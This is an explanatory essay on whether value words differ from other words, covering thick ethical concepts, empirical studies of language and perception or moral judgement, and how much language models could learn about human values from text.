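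These are good objections to a sharp line between value words and other words, but the "Helios" example also suggests something Taylor may have noticed. Pointing seems to help less the more a word involves people's way of life. To explain "Helios", an Athenian would have had to tell the visitor about gods, prayers and sacrifices, so the visitor would have had to learn part of a way of life to understand a word for a natural object. Value words usually involve a lot of people's way of life. Even "dog" depends partly on human interests. Taylor says that people tend to learn it before "mammal" or "dachshund" because it marks the distinction that matters most in practice.

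### Who counts as chaste?

Some value words describe as well as evaluate, and philosophers have seen this as another reason to think value words are special. Thick value words, such as "cruel", "generous" and "chaste", do both, while thin ones, such as "good" and "wrong", only evaluate. If you hear that Ann did something bad, you know almost nothing about what she did, but if you hear that it was selfish, you know that she put herself before other people.

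The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced these labels in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that whether a thick word applies depends on how the world is, but when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act. The entry cites the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, among others, for the view that such words cast doubt on any sharp division between facts and values.

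McDowell gave the best-known argument that nobody can separate the two sides of a thick word. He imagines a close community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who is trying to learn the word for it. If the word is "chaste", the argument goes like this:

1. If the word combined a separate description with a separate evaluation, the description alone would settle which people are chaste.
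2. The outsider could then learn the description and apply the word correctly to new people, without trying to understand why anyone admires them.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So the word does not combine a separate description with a separate evaluation.

McDowell requires the outsider to make some sense of the community's admiration, but not to share it. The outsider must also be able to judge new cases and notice his own mistakes, so memorising who the neighbours have called chaste so far is not enough.

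The word "cruel" shows why somemight accept the third step. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, discuss the suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causes deep suffering". The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but were not normally cruel. But someone who deliberately debauches a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels any pain. A person who understands what is bad about cruelty can see why the word applies to the second case and not the first, while a person who had only the description would get both wrong.

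Williams thought that words like these have a point only within a particular outlook. He imagined an unreflective society whose members used thick words but no thin ones. If they began to ask whether their way of life was a good one, he thought, they might give up their old words and so lose the knowledge they had expressed with them. But they might instead keep the old concepts and just stop using them to praise people, as many people today understand "chaste" well enough without admiring chastity.

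### Frugal hosts, Spartan soldiers and a dull carnival

Blackburn replies that in ordinary talk, people do separate what a thick word describes from the attitude it expresses. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. He also thinks critics of a word need to make this separation. Some men, he says, call a woman "cute" because they admire women who look childlike and unthreatening. To object to this, you have to be able to describe the look without admiring it.

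Blackburn's opponents can reply that a speaker may mean something unusual by a word without changing what the word means, as someone might say "prune" while thinking of fresh plums. They can also accept that "cute" implies something about a childlike look, which leaves a critic free to deny that this look deserves admiration in a grown woman. Blackburn's examples show that people sometimes use a thick word without approval, but they don't show that an outsider could learn the word from a description alone, which is what McDowell denied.

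Elstein and Hurka accept that an outsider could not do this, but deny that thick words are therefore indivisible. They say McDowell assumes that the descriptive part of a thick word must settle exactly what the word applies to. This is true of an insulting name for Germans, since anyone who can tell who is German knows whom the speaker means. But a description can be incomplete. On their analysis, someone who calls a distribution of goods just says that it is good because of something about how it shares things out, without specifying what. One person may think equal shares make it good, and another that rewarding merit does. Locke thought that people with different definitions of a moral word were disputing about a sound, but Elstein and Hurka can say that these two disagree about justice. To predict which distributions either of them will call just, an outsider has to know what that person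 thinks makes a distribution good.

Elstein and Hurka treat courage differently, because its description contains an evaluation. A courageous person accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of something good enough to justify it. The Spartans who died fighting the Persians at Thermopylae were courageous if Greek civilisation was worth their lives. Someone who lets a robber kill him to save a nickel is only foolhardy. An outsider therefore has to know what the community considers worth dying for. But he could find this out without studying its talk about courage, perhaps by seeing what people protect and pay for in peacetime. Elstein and Hurka analyse cruelty similarly, as causing something bad because one wants it or doesn't care about it, and this gives the right answer about both the surgeons and the gifted young person.

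They also consider the reply that people can recognise a goal as good only because they already think risking harm for it would be courageous. They answer that the Spartans were courageous because Greece was worth preserving, not the other way round. This seems right about courage, but it is harder to apply to chastity, because it is difficult to say what good sexual restraint serves without describing the sexual morality that gives the word its purpose.

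Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning at all. People who reject traditional sexual morality are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but they are just as reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. Someone who asks this question hasn't said that anybody is good, so the approval seems to belong to the background of the conversation and not to what the sentence states. People can also set the usual evaluation aside and still make sense, as when a man complains that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that next year's will be. Väyrynen thinks that because hearers know people seldom use "chaste" neutrally, they normally assume that a speaker who uses it approves.

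It is still odd to say, "That was selfish, but I don't mean it was bad in any way." Willemsen and Reuter presented the first experimental study of thick words in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their later results support the judgment that such sentences sound wrong. Väyrynen can reply that speakers may be able to suspend an assumption in other ways, as the man at the carnival does, even if they cannot cancel it so bluntly. Brent Kyle thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, and he gives a different explanation of people's reluctance to talk about Isolde. On his view, people who think sexual restraint is never good in itself will think nobody is chaste, so they will avoid questions that suggest somebody might be. These examples do not decide between the two accounts.

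In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that thick words are hard to match with plain descriptions for general reasons that have nothing in particular to do with evaluation. One may be that many of these words depend on context. A remark that is rude in a courtroom may be harmless in a pub. "Heavy" also depends on context, since a heavy suitcase can weigh less than a light piano. If this is the main reason an outsider would struggle with "rude", the difficulty doesn't show that value words are special.

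### What gardeners call a weed

Even if McDowell is right, his argument would prove that "cruel" has an evaluative shape, meaning that cruel acts have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out without understanding what is bad about them. It would not prove that people care about cruelty only because they have a word for it.

The word "weed" also groups things by how people value them. Dandelions, bindweed and stray potato plants share no botanical feature that distinguishes them from all other plants. A botanist who had no idea what gardeners want could not predict which plant a gardener would pull up next. Gardeners already wanted room for their beans before anyone invented the word "weed", and that is why the word was useful. McDowell's argument is compatible with the same order for "cruel", with the condemnation coming before the word. His outsider has to understand what the community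 admires and condemns, but that doesn't settle how the community came to admire and condemn it.

The argument is also about concepts, and a person might have a concept without a word for it. Herder and Davidson would object that nobody has concepts without language. But if this is true of "cruel", it is also true of "horse", so it would not make value words special.

Thick words probably differ in how expressive they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's view that even toddlers can know what it takes to obey "Be kind to your brother". A toddler who already pats her brother when he cries may only be learning the word for this. But a child who is told to be patriotic has probably never felt anything like patriotism, and she may come to feel it partly through songs and stories that use the word.

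If the argument fails, that doesn't refute Taylor either, because whether a word has separable parts is a different question from whether a concern depends on a word. Elstein and Hurka may be right that courage consists of simpler parts, but people could still have come to value it partly because poets named it and sang about it.

### Pain, promises and citizens

A more useful question is which things could exist, and which things people could care about, if people had no word for them. The answer differs for thin value words, thick value words, words for social standing and institutions, and words for natural things.

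| Kind of word | Could the thing exist with no word for it? | Could people care about it with no word for it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin value words:** "good", "wrong" | Yes, if moral realism is true | They could seek some things and avoid others, but perhaps not ask whether their whole way of life was good |
| **Thick value words:** "cruel", "chaste" | Cruelty could. Sexual restraint could too, but it would be chastity only among people who saw some point in it | Probably in the case of cruelty; less clearly in the case of chastity |
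| **Words for social standing and institutions:** "promise", "citizen" | Only if people had other words or signs that did the same work | Not about promises or citizenship as such, though they could care about being able to rely on one another |
| **Words for natural things:** "sun", "horse" | Yes | Yes, since anyone can enjoy the warmth of the sun |

An animal's pain is the clearest case of something that matters without words. A dog with a broken leg whimpers and keeps its weight off the leg. Taylor does not treat animals as indifferent to the world, since he says that a hungry animal goes for food and one faced with a predator runs away. The dog may have no values, only a wish for the pain to stop. But its pain gives a passer-by a reason to help, whatever anyone says about it, just as the baited bear's pain did.

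A promise is at the other extreme. A man who says "I promise to bring your ladder back on Saturday" creates a new obligation for himself. A handshake might do the same, but only among people who already understand that someone can bind himself to do something. This is an excellent example, for the expressive theory, of language helping to make something, but the promise is not itself a value. People promise trivial things and sometimes wicked ones, and it is better for a hired killer to break his promise than to keep it.

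People value faithfulness to promises, which depends on language because promising does, just as a negotiator's good faith depends on bargaining. People can be reliable without promising anything, so a designative theorist who describes keeping promises as only being reliable leaves something out. A man who goes for a walk at the same time every day is reliable, but if he stays at home one afternoon, he wrongs the neighbour who sets her clock by him only if he had promised to come.

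Citizenship works in a similar way. Forster reports that one of Taylor's examples is the entry of notions of equality into ancient Greek politics. A farmer can resent taking orders from a nobleman without any political vocabulary, but he cannot want an equal vote in the assembly unless he has some idea of assemblies and votes. Wanting a vote is also different from wanting powerful men to stop pushing him around, because a kind nobleman who left him alone would satisfy that wish without giving him a vote.

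Like the distinction between public and private occasions, a relationship can depend on speech without having a name. Taylor calls the terms on which people deal with one another "social footings", and one of his examples is treating someone in an avuncular manner. An older colleague can tease and advise a younger one as an uncle might. They establish this relationship through how they talk to each other, even if neither has heard the word "avuncular".

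### How much can Taylor still claim?

One defensible position is that all language is constitutive, meaning that people could not have concepts of horses or of virtues without language. Forster's objections to the asymmetry favour this view, on which value words are important but no more so than other words.

A narrower position is that language helps to make some values and not others. Faithfulness to promises, good faith and equal citizenship are good candidates, because each depends on a practice that people could not have without language. Concern about pain is a poor candidate. Someone can hold the narrower position and also believe that all concepts depend on language.

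A sceptic can maintain that no value depends on words in this strong sense. She can accept that words spread concerns, sharpen them and group them together, as Locke said "parricide" did for one kind of killing. She will say that the farmer who wants a vote has applied an old dislike of being ruled to a new institution. Her view is consistent, and she does not have to explain how words could make people care about anything new. But she has to find an older concern behind every apparently new one, and the more general she makes the older concern, the less it explains. A dislike of being ruled does not explain why the farmer wants a vote rather than a hut in the mountains, where nobody would rule him.

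The narrower position fits promises and citizenship best. It is much harder to defend for thick words such as "chaste" and for *kallos*, the cases where Taylor most needs it. People have to learn a way of life to understand these words, but a way of life includes upbringing, example, ritual and punishment as well as talk. A boy in Aristotle's Athens could have watched how his father greeted soldiers who had stood firm, and learned to admire them that way.

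## What does evidence about human speakers show?

Nobody can bring up the boy in Athens both with and without the word *kallos*, but researchers can compare people whose languages draw different distinctions, ask bilinguals the same question in either of their languages, and study people who have not yet learned a language or have lost one. Much of this work tests linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that people's language affects how they perceive and think. It is also called the Whorfian hypothesis, after the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. But many of the best-known experiments are about colour, where Taylor expects words to matter little.

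### Two blues or one?

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a survey in which speakers of 20 languages marked the range and best examples of each of their basic colour words on a colour chart. The best examples were much the same across languages. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) summarises the view that grew out of this work, that languages have between two and eleven basic colour categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. If so, colour words label groupings that people would make anyway, as a designative theorist would expect. But most of the speakers lived near San Francisco and also knew English, which may have made their answers more alike.

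Berlin and Kay noticed that Russian might be an exception. It has no general word for blue, so a speaker has to call a light shade *goluboy* and a dark one *siniy*. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested whether this affects how fast people can tell shades apart. They showed 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower squares matched it.

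When the shades were close, the Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds on average if the wrong square had the same Russian name as the right one, and 1,164 if it had the other name. The speed advantage from different names disappeared when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits during the task, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. English speakers had no such advantage in any condition.

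The Russian speakers were apparently using the two names silently during the task. If speaking Russian had permanently changed how people see blue, rehearsing digits should have made no difference. A designative theorist can accept that the names helped, since labels on jars also help people find the jam faster.

Later studies cast doubt on the effect itself. Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls in Aberdeen, then with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. They found no advantage in either experiment. They suggest that the original result came from the darkest shades, which take longer to tell apart, and from a Russian group that was slow overall. They did find that Russian speakers switched from one name to the other more sharply than the controls switched from "dark blue" to "light blue".

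In a far larger study, *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, Vanek, Hilton and colleagues (2025) tested 3,912 native speakers of 80 languages. In a game, participants saw a grid of blue tiles with the middle one missing and quickly chose which of two tiles completed it. Sixteen of the languages have separate words for light and dark blue, but their speakers were neither significantly faster nor significantly more accurate than the rest.

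Some of the most influential evidence came from brain recordings. An earlier study had found that Greek speakers, who also have two words for blue, showed a stronger brain response to a change between light and dark blue than to a similar change in green. The response came within a quarter of a second, although the colours were irrelevant to the task. In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) did not find this difference in 27 Russian speakers. In two further experiments, with 36 and 25 people, the early response depended on contrast, especially in brightness, and not on whether the colours had different names.

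Some evidence suggests that language does have an effect. PsyPost's *Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* describes five experiments on speakers of Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one. Effects on memory are easier to find. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* discusses experiments in which people saw a colour and shortly afterwards had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when one colour was green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better when the two colours had different names in Berinmo.

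The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Winawer and colleagues quote, finds such results banal, because people who remember a colour's name as well as its look have two chances of getting it right. Even if he is wrong, the results would not settle the dispute about values, because Taylor could accept that words have little effect on colours, and a designative theorist could accept that words help people sort colours faster.

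### The Russian for "arm"

Comparisons of emotion words come closer to the question. Many of these comparisons use colexification, where a language has one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which can mean humorous or odd, and Russian *ruka*, which means both arm and hand. If two concepts share a word in many languages, people probably find them similar.

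Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues used this method in 2019 to compare emotion words in 2,474 languages. They found that which emotions share a word varies considerably between language families, and that families whose speakers live near one another are more alike. But every family mainly separated pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, and calm feelings from agitated ones. *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) later found that the concepts with the most links to other emotions were "good", "want", "bad" and "love".

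These findings can support both theories. An expressive theorist would expect the differences if people's feelings partly depend on their words, and Hobbes would have expected the common structure because he thought that people are pleased or displeased by things before they name them. *Discovering the structure and organization of a free Cantonese emotion-label word association* cites the 2019 study among work suggesting that language shapes emotional experience.

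However, the study compared dictionaries and word lists, not feelings. Russian speakers can tell an arm from a hand, even though they commonly use one word for both. If a language has one word for grief and regret, its speakers may likewise know the difference between mourning a brother and wishing they had visited him. Finding out whether they feel grief and regret differently from English speakers would require studying the speakers themselves.

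New evidence also challenges Taylor's view that languages diverge more over human meanings than over natural things. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), which covers 81 languages, reports a recurring contrast between areas of meaning and predicts that when people judge how meanings are related, speakers of different languages will agree more about social and cultural meanings than about nature and motion. Taylor would presumably have predicted the reverse. He could reply that two languages may both connect "honour" with "shame" and "family" even though their speakers would fight over different insults. Still, anyone who claims that value words are especially hard to match across languages now needs to explain what kind of mismatch a survey like this would miss.

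### Would you push him in Spanish?

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked people to imagine standing on a footbridge above a railway. Five people further along the line will die unless the participant stops an approaching train by pushing a heavy man into its path. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 317 participants in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read the story in their native language or a foreign one. Twenty percent of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language.

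The second experiment had 725 participants and added a less upsetting dilemma, in which pulling a switch diverts the train onto a track where it will kill one person and not five. The percentages are those who chose to sacrifice one person:

| Dilemma and participants | In their native language | In a foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| **Footbridge,** native English speakers | 18% (English) | 40% (Spanish) |
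| **Footbridge,** native Spanish speakers | 19% (Spanish) | 47% (English) |
| **Switch,** both groups together | 81% | 80% |

Spanish itself did not make people more willing to push, because native Spanish speakers were less willing in Spanish than in a foreign language. People using a foreign language were not simply guessing either, because guesses would have brought the percentage willing to use the switch down towards 50%.

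Later work suggests a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with a total of 9,672 people. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) overall and 0.32 in dilemmas where the agent harms someone directly, but they found no reliable effect in impersonal dilemmas like the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports another meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was below the usual threshold for "small". According to *Not all bilinguals are the same*, the effect also depends on how well people say they know the foreign language.

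It doesn't appear in every personal decision, either. Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* describes a study of 160 Spanish–English bilinguals who considered two problems that were more realistic. The language affected whether they would report their best friend's crime to the police, but not whether they would tell their partner they had been unfaithful.

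### Emotional distance or a different value?

Suppose a woman from Madrid would push the man when she reads the story in English but not when she reads it in Spanish. A likely explanation is that the English words upset her less. She may have learned "push" from a textbook, but she heard *empujar* as a small child, from an adult who was angry with her for doing it. It would be strange to conclude that she values the man's life less in English, because she learned nothing about him or about killing by changing languages, and she would probably be just as shocked in either language to hear that somebody had really pushed him.

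There is independent evidence that foreign words arouse weaker feelings. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) reviews studies in which words such as "death" and "cancer" produced a smaller skin response, a physical sign of emotion, in a language people had learned at school. The effect of a foreign language on judgements also tends to disappear when the problem is unemotional or mainly about numbers.

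But weaker feelings may not be the whole explanation. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that a foreign language weakened people's feelings about both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but changed their answers only to the footbridge dilemma. The weaker feelings didn't account for this change. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes it harder for people to recall social and moral norms, which matters most when an action would break one.

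Research on everyday conduct fits this suggestion fairly well. In studies described in the 2026 review, people judged jumping a queue less wrong in a foreign language, but they also judged white lies less acceptable. Several studies that measured concern about harming someone separately from concern about the total outcome found that a foreign language reduced both, but reduced concern about harm more. So people who would push the man when the dilemma is in a foreign language may care a little less about both the harm and the outcome, rather than more about saving lives.

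The woman from Madrid had her values before she opened the booklet, and the language affected how strongly they influenced her answer, whether through weaker feelings or less accessible norms. An expressive theory of values requires a different kind of effect. It implies that people who lack certain words will lack certain values, but the participants understood the story in either language.

The result is also a problem for the simplest designative theory. If "push" and *empujar* stand for the same action, it shouldn't matter which one people read. Stevenson could answer that a word's emotive meaning comes from its history, and that a word someone has used since childhood has a longer history for her than one she learned at school. On this account, a word does more than label something, but only by causing feelings.

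### Puppets on a hill

If infants care about how others behave before they can speak, at least one moral concern can develop before words. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given the choice, infants at both six and ten months tended to reach for the helper.

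Critics suggested that the infants simply liked whichever character they connected with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin responded with experiments designed to separate the two explanations, and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. This would mean that the infants preferred the helper because it helped the climber do what it was trying to do.

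Other researchers have often failed to find the preference. In a related study, where a puppet tried to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate this result and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

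Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the largest test, a joint project by 37 laboratories with a final sample of 567 infants. Those who saw one character help the climber and another hinder it chose the helper 49% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

More recently, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that 11-month-olds did look more at a helper. The experiment used a scene with a ball instead of a hill, and measured where the infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect. Infants may therefore have a weak preference that appears only under some conditions, but the hill experiment is weaker evidence than people once thought.

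A reliable preference for the helper would support the designative theory only a little. An infant might like the helper as she likes a sweet taste, without thinking that helping is worth doing. Taylor could accept that the infant has the beginnings of a concern and still say that generosity, as something to live up to, comes later and needs language. The failed replications don't support Taylor, because children could start to care about helping at two or three by watching other people rather than by learning a word for it.

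### The first signers in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua shared no sign language. When schools brought many deaf children together, the children began to create one, and younger pupils who arrived later developed it further. The first users grew up with a much poorer language than those who followed, though both groups lived in the same country and often attended the same school.

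Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas published a small study of these signers in 2009. The adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing. They also did badly on a test of whether they understood that someone can have a false belief, even though the test required little language. Over the two years of the study, some of them developed richer language, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning a language contributes something to this understanding that social experience alone does not.

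Of all this evidence, the signers' progress is the most helpful to an expressive theorist, because the same people changed as their language did. It could bear indirectly on values, since a person who doesn't grasp that others can be mistaken can hardly object to deceit as such, although she can resent being tricked out of her lunch. But nobody tested whether the signers came to value honesty more, or differently. The new signs also came with more conversation about what people think, so it is hard to know how much the signs themselves contributed.

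### Thinking after a stroke

Adults with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, provide evidence on the other side. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review studies of these patients in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some of the patients can barely understand or produce a sentence. Some can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person believes.

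Brain scans of healthy people support this. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, becomes active when people understand or produce language, but stays largely inactive when they do sums, solve logic problems or think about someone else's state of mind. Fedorenko and colleagues add that, conversely, people with certain disorders speak almost normally but have trouble reasoning, and conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought that researchers have tested.

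The other half of their argument is that languages are well designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to put words that belong together close together, which makes sentences easier to follow. Ambiguity also supports this view, because it lets speakers reuse short words, and listeners can usually tell which meaning is intended. If people used language mainly for thinking, it would be odd for so many words to have several meanings, since thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person who has them.

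In a published reply, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) argues that language isn't *for* anything, any more than art is. People can use it to communicate, but he thinks that it creates thoughts and that they use it mainly to communicate with themselves. This is close to Humboldt's view of speech, but it doesn't explain how patients who have lost their language can still reason. Some neuroscientists object instead that the language network is only part of what the brain uses for language, because ordinary speech involves regions throughout the brain. If they are right, little activity in that network doesn't prove that language is playing no part.

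Patients with aphasia also learned to think while they still had language, so they show that adults can go on reasoning without words, but not that they could have learned to reason without them. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by pointing to deaf children who grow up with little or no access to any language. This deprivation harms and delays some of their abilities, but they can still learn mathematics and gain a rich knowledge of the world. This is strong evidence against the claim that all thought depends on language, which Herder and Davidson both made in some form.

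### Is a promise communication or thought?

None of this directly tests Taylor's narrower claim about values. The abilities that Fedorenko and her co-authors list don't include judging one's own desires as worthy or unworthy, or minding that somebody has broken a promise. A patient who has lost language after a stroke but can still do long division may or may not feel bound by a promise she made before it. If she does, she has kept a value without having the words for it, but words could have helped her acquire it.

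More importantly, whether language is for communication or for thought is a separate question from whether the designative or the expressive theory is right. Promising to return a ladder and apologising to a neighbour are both forms of communication. So even if language is a tool for communication, the values that depend on such acts, such as faithfulness to promises, still depend on language. The 2024 paper describes communication mainly as sharing knowledge, thoughts and feelings that people already have, as Locke did. But its evidence about short words and sentence structure is compatible with a wider view of what people do when they talk. The paper also accepts that language has transformed human culture, which is where Taylor thinks many values come from.

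The evidence does threaten Taylor's account of emotions like envy. If patients can work out what other people believe without using words, perhaps one of them could also realise, without words, that her anger at a neighbour is really envy. That would suggest that the realisation, not the word, changes the feeling. She would have learned about envy while she could still speak, so the case wouldn't show that someone who had never had language could do the same. But it would count against the view that she has to find the word to see her feeling differently.

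### Learning a word and coming to care

No study has yet isolated a value that arose only because people learned a word, but researchers have studied speakers who recently acquired colour words. In *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025) studied the Himba, a remote population whose language used to have one word for both blue and green and now has two. Because the Himba still have no words for purples, the researchers could compare colours with new names, colours with old names and colours with no names.

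Values are harder to study in this way because a value word usually arrives with new stories, examples, rewards and punishments, whereas colours can stay the same when a language gains a word for them. A child may learn the word "patriotic" at a parade, holding a flag while her grandfather cries beside her. If she later loves her country, the word may have helped, but so may the parade. A fair comparison would need other children who had the same experiences at parades but never heard the word or any equivalent.

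## What could a system learn about human values from text alone?

How much a language model could learn about human values from text alone depends partly on what words contribute to those values. A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text, and then usually train on human or machine judgements of its answers. A model trained only on text is almost the reverse of a child who goes to parades but never hears the word "patriotic". It has processed the word in thousands of sentences, but it has never seen a flag or a crying grandfather.

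The answer also depends on what counts as learning. A historian can find out what the Spartans honoured without honouring it herself, so a system might learn a great deal about values without holding any itself.

### Thrifty, stingy and generous

People may call the same careful spender "thrifty" if they approve of him and "stingy" if they don't. A system could pick up this difference from the words that occur nearby. According to the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, language models draw on distributional semantics, which treats a word's meaning as its distribution across a large body of text. Suppose somebody counts how often four other words appear in the same sentence as "thrifty", "stingy" and "generous". These counts are invented:

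| | "saved" | "gave" | "admired" | "resented" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"thrifty"** | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **"stingy"** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| **"generous"** | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

A common way to compare two rows is cosine similarity. The first step is to multiply the two numbers in each column and add up the results. For "thrifty" and "stingy", this gives (8 × 7) + (1 × 2) + (6 × 1) + (1 × 7) = 71. The sum is then divided by the product of the rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The lengths here are √102 and √103, so the similarity is 71 ÷ 102.5, or 0.69. A score of 1 means that the two words appear alongside the same other words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have none of those words in common.

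| Pair | All four columns | "saved" and "gave" only | "admired" and "resented" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thrifty" and "stingy" | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| "thrifty" and "generous" | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| "stingy" and "generous" | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Overall, "thrifty" is closer to "stingy" than to "generous", because thrifty and stingy people do much the same things with their money. But if we look only at admiration and resentment, "thrifty" matches "generous" exactly. So a system can learn from text to distinguish two words for the same behaviour by how people evaluate it.

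A language model learns to predict the next word in billions of texts rather than storing a table like this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes this process, in which training strengthens the internal connections that led to good predictions. Representing that the sister has insulted her brother helps a model predict how a sentence beginning "When his sister called him stingy, he" will continue. A model also takes account of the other words in a passage, so it can treat "never gave" differently from "gave", which the table lumps together.

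The table's scores would be the same if people swapped the meanings of "admired" and "resented", so they don't show which words are praise. They also don't show how little a rich man has to give before he counts as stingy. A table of counts is neither "action-guiding" nor "guided by the world", whereas Williams, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, said thick concepts are both.

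*Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) warns that the scores also depend heavily on the choice of texts. In posts by people who hope to retire at forty, for example, "stingy" might often appear near "admired". Even a perfect record of what people resent would not show whether they are right to resent it.

### Two theories, four answers

Someone who accepts either the designative or the expressive theory can be optimistic or pessimistic about learning values from text.

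| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| **Designative** | People use "stingy" in regular ways, and this use does enough to connect the word with what it stands for | Text contains only the label "stingy", and the behaviour and the resentment are somewhere else |
| **Expressive** | Arguing about who is stingy is part of how people come to have this value, and text is full of such arguments | Calling someone stingy expresses something only if the speaker can feel let down and can tell that the word fits |

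### The octopus and the bear

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for designative pessimism. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It never sees the islands, but it gets so good at predicting replies that it can take one person's place in casual conversation. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

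Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. This is not quite Locke's theory, but it also puts meaning outside the words. Durt, Froese and Fuchs note in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that if form and meaning are neatly divided, it is surprising that calculations on form alone can produce text that makes new sense to people.

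Bender and Koller's octopus story is out of date as a prediction of what systems could do. Many people have written about bears, so a chatbot can now give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller could reply that their conclusion was about meaning, not usefulness. But the story was convincing because the octopus failed, and if it had given good advice, it would be harder to say what it lacked.

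Suppose the islanders also complain about a third person who is stingy with his coconuts. On Hobbes's account, "stingy" stands for both his behavior and the speaker's reaction to it, and the octopus has encountered neither. It could still learn that people who call each other stingy tend to quarrel.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that every expression needs speakers' intentions to give it a meaning, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions. This newer pessimistic argument doesn't rely on a lack of contact with the world. If someone says "There is something in the boot", for example, only her intention settles whether she is speaking Canadian English, in which a boot is footwear, or British English, in which it may be part of a car. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a boy of 130 centimetres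 if the speaker means that he is tall for a five-year-old.

Even if they are right, their conclusion is about what a model's outputs mean, not what its training text contains. They accept that people can gain knowledge from those outputs, so a system whose sentences meant nothing could still carry a lot of information about what people resent.

### What Luke said about Peano

The designative optimist thinks that words in a text already have connections to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. He read that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. So his word refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. If ants happened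 to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would not refer to anybody.

The difference, on this view, is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model's training text also comes from this community, so it is more than a collection of shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, but they think this depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, not on whether it has encountered the things it talks about. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) replies that joining such a community may take more than inheriting its words. Hilary Putnam thought that speakers also had to intend to refer to the same kind of thing as everyone else.

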